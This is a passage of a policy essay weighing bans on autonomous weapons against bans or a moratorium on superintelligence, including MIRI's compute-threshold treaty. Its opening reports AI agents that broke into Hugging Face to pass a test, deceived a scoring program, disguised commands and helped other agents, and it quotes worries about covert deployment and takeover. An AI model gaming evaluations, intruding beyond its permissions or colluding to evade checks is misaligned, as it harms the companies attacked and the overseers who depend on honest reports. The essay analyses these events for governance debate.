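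These findings are strong evidence for one part of the extended argument, because the agents attacked even though nobody had entrusted them with a decision to attack anyone. The findings also weaken Kaplan's case. Soon after the news broke, he wrote in Persuasion that the incident proved AI has no goals of its own, because the model had "dutifully reported its results". A month later, METR described agents that disguised commands and risked failing their own tasks to help other agents. All of this could still be seen as an extreme way of pursuing an assigned goal, a passing score, but that distinction makes little difference to someone whose company the agents have broken into.

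The evidence does not show that nobody could control a superintelligence. The agents were trying to deceive a scoring program and rarely seemed to care about hiding from people. The test called for hacking, and Kaplan notes that OpenAI had disabled safeguards against it. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, and OpenAI later deactivated the main model, so people regained control. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

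The investigation also has gaps. METR's staff could not query the model most involved, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. They relied heavily on OpenAI's own models to read the transcripts, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. In a long discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that nobody should call such a report independent. The more likely effect of these limits is that METR missed some misconduct, so they give little reason for reassurance.

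Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, drew a much more alarming conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50%" of the way to an AI takeover. She expects that within about six months agents will be capable of setting up a covert, lasting deployment inside an AI company. The percentage is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring this. She is more persuasive when she observes that the agents could easily have focused on fooling investigators, and that if later agents do, people may see much less of what happened.

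Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, makes a broader argument in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He recalls that before the first atomic test in 1945, scientists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and found it extraordinarily unlikely. He says today's AI scientists have no comparable calculation and no means in sight of controlling systems cleverer than people. His argument requires only agreement that developers should show control is possible before they go ahead, not proof that it is impossible.

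### The two prohibitions compared

Even if superintelligence is dangerous enough to ban, a ban might be harder to write or enforce than one on autonomous weapons. The table compares the two bans on six points that affected earlier disarmament treaties.

| | Autonomous weapons | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Definable object | States have a working description, with hard cases | No test shows where ordinary AI ends, so drafts limit computing power instead |
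| Legitimate uses | Defence against missiles, and possibly more precise attacks | Potentially very large ones in medicine and science |
| Identifiable victims | Yes, soldiers and civilians in Ukraine | None so far, though potentially everyone |
| Stigma | Considerable, especially for weapons that hunt people | Weak, since companies openly announce it as their goal |
| Verification | Hard, because the autonomy is software inside a drone | Easier for now, because training needs huge data centres |
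| Incentive to defect | Strong, especially when an enemy jams radio links | Very strong for anyone who expects to stay in control, otherwise none |

The Holy See's allies already distinguish between autonomous weapons that should be banned and those that may have legitimate uses. In *The machines must not choose who dies*, Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit in training who has worked in humanitarian aid, takes Leo's call to "disarm" AI literally for autonomous weapons. Owuamanam wants states to ban those designed to target people and strictly limit the rest. A similar distinction for superintelligence would have to separate powerful general systems from narrower ones.

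Kaplan objects that no "black line test" separates today's systems from superintelligent ones, so a ban would have to stop nearly all advanced research. Kaplan is right that there is no such test, but laws often use a measurable substitute for a danger they cannot measure. Nobody knows at which drink a particular driver becomes unsafe, so the law sets a blood alcohol limit, which catches some people who could have driven home safely. A limit on computing power would likewise block some harmless AI.

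A ban on superintelligence is harder to win politically because superintelligence has no victims yet. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* points to daily battlefield casualties from autonomous weapons in Ukraine, and pictures of casualties moved governments to ban landmines. The ban on blinding lasers did not depend on there being many victims, but armies gave up little by accepting it. Giving up superintelligence would be harder, because many governments expect it to be the most valuable technology there is.

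A ban on superintelligence has one clear advantage over a ban on autonomous weapons, which is that it would be easier to verify. Miotti notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. The data centres use as much power as small cities, and the Federation of American Scientists has mapped the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates from free satellite images. Kaplan replies that such buildings can equally well stream films or process shopping orders, and compares inferring their purpose to assuming that every speedboat off South America is carrying drugs. He is right that satellite images can't show what a data centre is used for. Inspectors could use the images to decide where to go, but would then need to check what the chips are doing.

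States also no longer routinely agree to inspections. Uppsala University (2026) counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

Contracts already reward companies that defect from limits on military AI. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a researcher who warned of "a race to the bottom" after the Pentagon replaced Anthropic with OpenAI. The pressure to defect may be greater with superintelligence, because governments increasingly see being first as a matter of survival, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*.

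Secretly keeping autonomous drones gives a country an advantage whatever it believes about ethics, whereas secretly building a superintelligence helps a country only if it can control the result. Miotti and Browne therefore argue that no state has an interest in breaking a ban on superintelligence. This holds only for states that share their view of the danger. A government that thinks its engineers can manage the risk has a strong reason to cheat, so a treaty would depend on rivals reaching similar beliefs about a technology that does not yet exist.

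### Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

The Holy See joined the International Atomic Energy Agency when it began work in 1957, and accepts peaceful uses of nuclear energy while condemning nuclear weapons. The Nation (Thailand) reported that Leo has compared the need to govern AI with the Church's long campaign for nuclear disarmament. The comparison shows how states can allow a technology but forbid one application of it.

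About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations need 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb needs around 90. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to either level, and a country that has reached 4 per cent has done more than half the work of reaching 90. The Non-Proliferation Treaty nevertheless leaves enrichment legal. It forbids most of its parties to make weapons, protects their right to nuclear power, and requires them to let inspectors check that no material goes missing.

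A rule against delegating irreversible decisions would work like the prohibition on making a nuclear bomb, because it would forbid one use of a technology and allow others. A ban on superintelligence is closer to a limit on uranium enrichment, because it would stop everyone at a certain capability whatever they intended to do with it. Iran accepted such a limit in 2015, when it agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for fifteen years. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and by 2021 Iran was enriching to 60 per cent.

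Physicists know roughly how much enriched uranium makes a bomb, but nobody knows how much computing makes a superintelligence, and the amount falls as engineers find better methods. More fundamentally, Browne notes, a nuclear weapon is "an instrument rather than an agent" and cannot improve itself or resist a shutdown. A reactor cannot turn into a bomb overnight, but a superintelligence licensed only to design medicines could still do everything else. Until somebody had solved the problem of how to control it, states could not safely permit peaceful superintelligence and ban the military kind. Narrow AI, such as a program that only reads X-rays, is a better counterpart to a nuclear power station.

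### Why some premises lead to "never" and others to "not yet"

Three different rules could count as an extension of the Holy See's case, and each needs different premises.

| Rule | What its supporters must accept | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| No AI may make an irreversible decision that requires moral judgement | Machines cannot make moral judgements, and people may not delegate such decisions to them | Never |
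| No one may build superintelligence until developers show they can control it | Loss of control is a serious risk, its harm could be permanent, and a halt would reduce it | When the evidence is good enough |
| No one may ever build superintelligence | Control will never be possible, or building it would be wrong even under control | Never |

If engineers proved that a superintelligent system does exactly what people tell it to, a moratorium based on the risk of losing control would have served its purpose, and its supporters should lift it. The rule against delegation would still apply, because on the Holy See's account even an obedient machine makes no moral judgement. An army therefore could not let it choose whom to kill, however well it chose.

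The incapacity argument supports a permanent ban on delegation only if no machine will ever acquire a conscience. It gives almost no reason to ban development, since building a system does not break the rule against delegation if nobody delegates anything to it. Arguments from risk can justify stopping development, but they depend on facts that may change. A permanent ban on development would therefore need a premise that neither argument contains.

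### A ban on delegating irreversible decisions

This rule would be the smallest extension of the weapons campaign. It requires no forecast, so governments that disagree completely about the future of AI could sign it. It would apply to systems already in use, including any that could launch a nuclear missile or decide to withdraw a patient's life support. Even Kaplan, who thinks a ban on superintelligence is absurd, wants regulation "to limit what we are permitted to do with AI".

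One objection to extending the rule beyond weapons is that it would cover too much. Kaplan notes that car accidents kill more than a million people a year and estimates that self-driving vehicles could reduce the toll by 80 to 90 per cent. A rule that kept such cars off the road would result in an enormous number of avoidable deaths. Limiting the rule to decisions that each need a separate moral judgement would avoid this, but a legislature would then have to list those decisions. Deciding to end a patient's treatment surely belongs on the list. An electricity network that automatically cuts power to one district to save the rest is much harder to classify, because a person would be too slow to make the decision, but the district may contain patients on ventilators.

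People who fear superintelligence object that the rule covers too little. It binds only those who delegate, and nobody at OpenAI delegated the attack on Hugging Face in July. Miotti argues that international security rests on the assumption that people control the most dangerous weapons, and that a superintelligence would overturn it. The rule depends on the same assumption, so it cannot deal with a system that people don't control. Its supporters' only good answer is that it would still keep companies and armies from voluntarily giving AI systems power, and a system with less power is presumably easier to stop.

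### A moratorium until control is shown

Most published proposals are for a conditional halt of this kind. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would prevent superintelligence "under present conditions". The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Browne signed, also sets conditions for ending the halt.

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the United States and China begin with an agreement between themselves and invite others to join. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains how the agreement would work.

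The plan counts the arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Above 10²² operations, the developer would have to report the training and accept monitoring. Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, as would further training an existing model with more than 10²³. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models, beginning with GPT-4, that each used more than ten times the limit for new models. People could keep using current AI applications that are safe.

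Under the plan, any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth roughly $500,000, would have to move to a monitored site. The threshold is low to limit how fast hidden chips could train a model. An H100 running at about 40 per cent of its top speed does some 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 16 of them would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But they could reach the limit for further training in six months, which looks like a weak point. The plan would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, because these would let a small hidden cluster do more.

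A new technical body would inspect sites, protect whistleblowers and test models. A member could leave on twelve months' notice, during which the others could make sure it did not keep the means to build a superintelligence. Taking away chips is at least possible, unlike taking away a drone's targeting software.

The plan also recognizes members' right to carry out limited cyber or military strikes on a facility developing superintelligence, even in a country outside the agreement, if sanctions and other measures failed. MIRI argues that governments that understood the danger would consider such strikes anyway, and that rules would restrain them. The Holy See would find this right difficult to endorse. Leo accepts war only as self-defence "in the strictest sense", and it is hard to describe bombing a data centre because of what its owners might later create in those terms.

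Castro (2025), in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake*, objects that bans on superintelligence rest on speculation and would halt scientific progress, and prefers oversight such as incident monitoring. Kaplan adds that systems that could design a deadly virus might also design a universal vaccine. Castro also wrote that today's AI systems were tools and "not autonomous threats", a claim that has been harder to defend since July 2026. The argument about lost benefits is stronger, and a rough calculation helps show what it depends on.

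Suppose superintelligence would save ten million lives a year and a moratorium would delay it by ten years. Because of the delay, 100 million people would die who could have been saved. If losing control of superintelligence would kill all 8.2 billion people, the delay is worth it as long as it reduces the chance of losing control by more than about 1.2 percentage points. Critics therefore need to show that the risk is already tiny, or that waiting would hardly reduce it. Castro argues that the risk is tiny. It may be a better objection that waiting would hardly reduce it, because a moratorium saves nobody if the risk is the same when it ends.

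Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, told the podcast host Wiblin that he puts the chance of general superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 per cent. He nevertheless considers most proposals for governing it premature, because heavy regulation could lock in bad arrangements. He prefers several layers of technical defence together with private oversight. MIRI's plan partly addresses the risk of lock-in by reviewing the agreement every three years. But changes would need the approval of both Washington and Beijing, so either government could keep a bad rule in place for as long as it suited them.

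The condition for ending a moratorium is also hard to meet. Nobody can demonstrate control over a superintelligence without building one, and tests on weaker systems may mislead. Governments could raise the limit in small steps and examine each new generation of systems before allowing the next. Each step would be less risky than a single large jump, though the last might still produce a system that behaves in ways the earlier tests did not predict.

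Scher and colleagues think their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but admit that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will does not exist. In an earlier talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) also acknowledged that benign AI is hard to distinguish from dangerous AI. The usual reply about political will is that it can appear suddenly after a crisis. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, adds that strict monitoring and enforcement could deal with states that stay out. The Geneva talks are discouraging because twelve years of them have produced no binding rule on a much smaller class of machines. A bilateral agreement would at least not require persuading 128 governments.

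### Permanent renunciation

Supporters of a permanent ban could argue that a moratorium would prolong the race to build superintelligence. Companies would keep their laboratories and lobby to end the halt, whereas a permanent ban would give investors a reason to put their money elsewhere. Supporters could also appeal to dignity, arguing that if a superintelligence ran the economy and settled disputes better than any parliament, people might be safe and rich but no longer responsible for their common life. The friar Paolo Benanti comes near this position in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, in which he argues for a moral duty to ensure that AI never becomes humanity's master.

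But a duty never to let AI rule is different from a duty never to build it. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* quotes Benanti's condition that development must not proceed "without sufficient oversight", which implies that it could proceed with enough oversight. Miotti calls for a prohibition without saying when it should end, but his main reason is that no technical solution is in sight, which would no longer hold if one came into sight.

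The objections to a moratorium apply more strongly to a permanent ban. It would deny cures to people not yet born because of what engineers could not do in the 2020s. It would also become harder to enforce. Miotti himself expects that within a few years building a superintelligence might take so few resources that nobody could monitor it. Inspectors who now need to watch a few hundred data centres might eventually have to watch ordinary offices and homes, and a government with that power could do a great deal of harm even without superintelligence. A supporter can reply that later generations could repeal the ban, but then it is really a very long moratorium.

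The Holy See has sought a permanent ban on making something before, when it campaigned at the United Nations against all human cloning, including cloning for medical research. In March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The Holy See thought cloning itself wronged someone, because it regards the embryo that researchers create and destroy as a human life. Training an AI system has no comparable victim, and Leo opposes treating such systems as persons. A Catholic argument for never building a superintelligence would have to identify some other wrong in building it, one that would remain even if the machine were perfectly safe.
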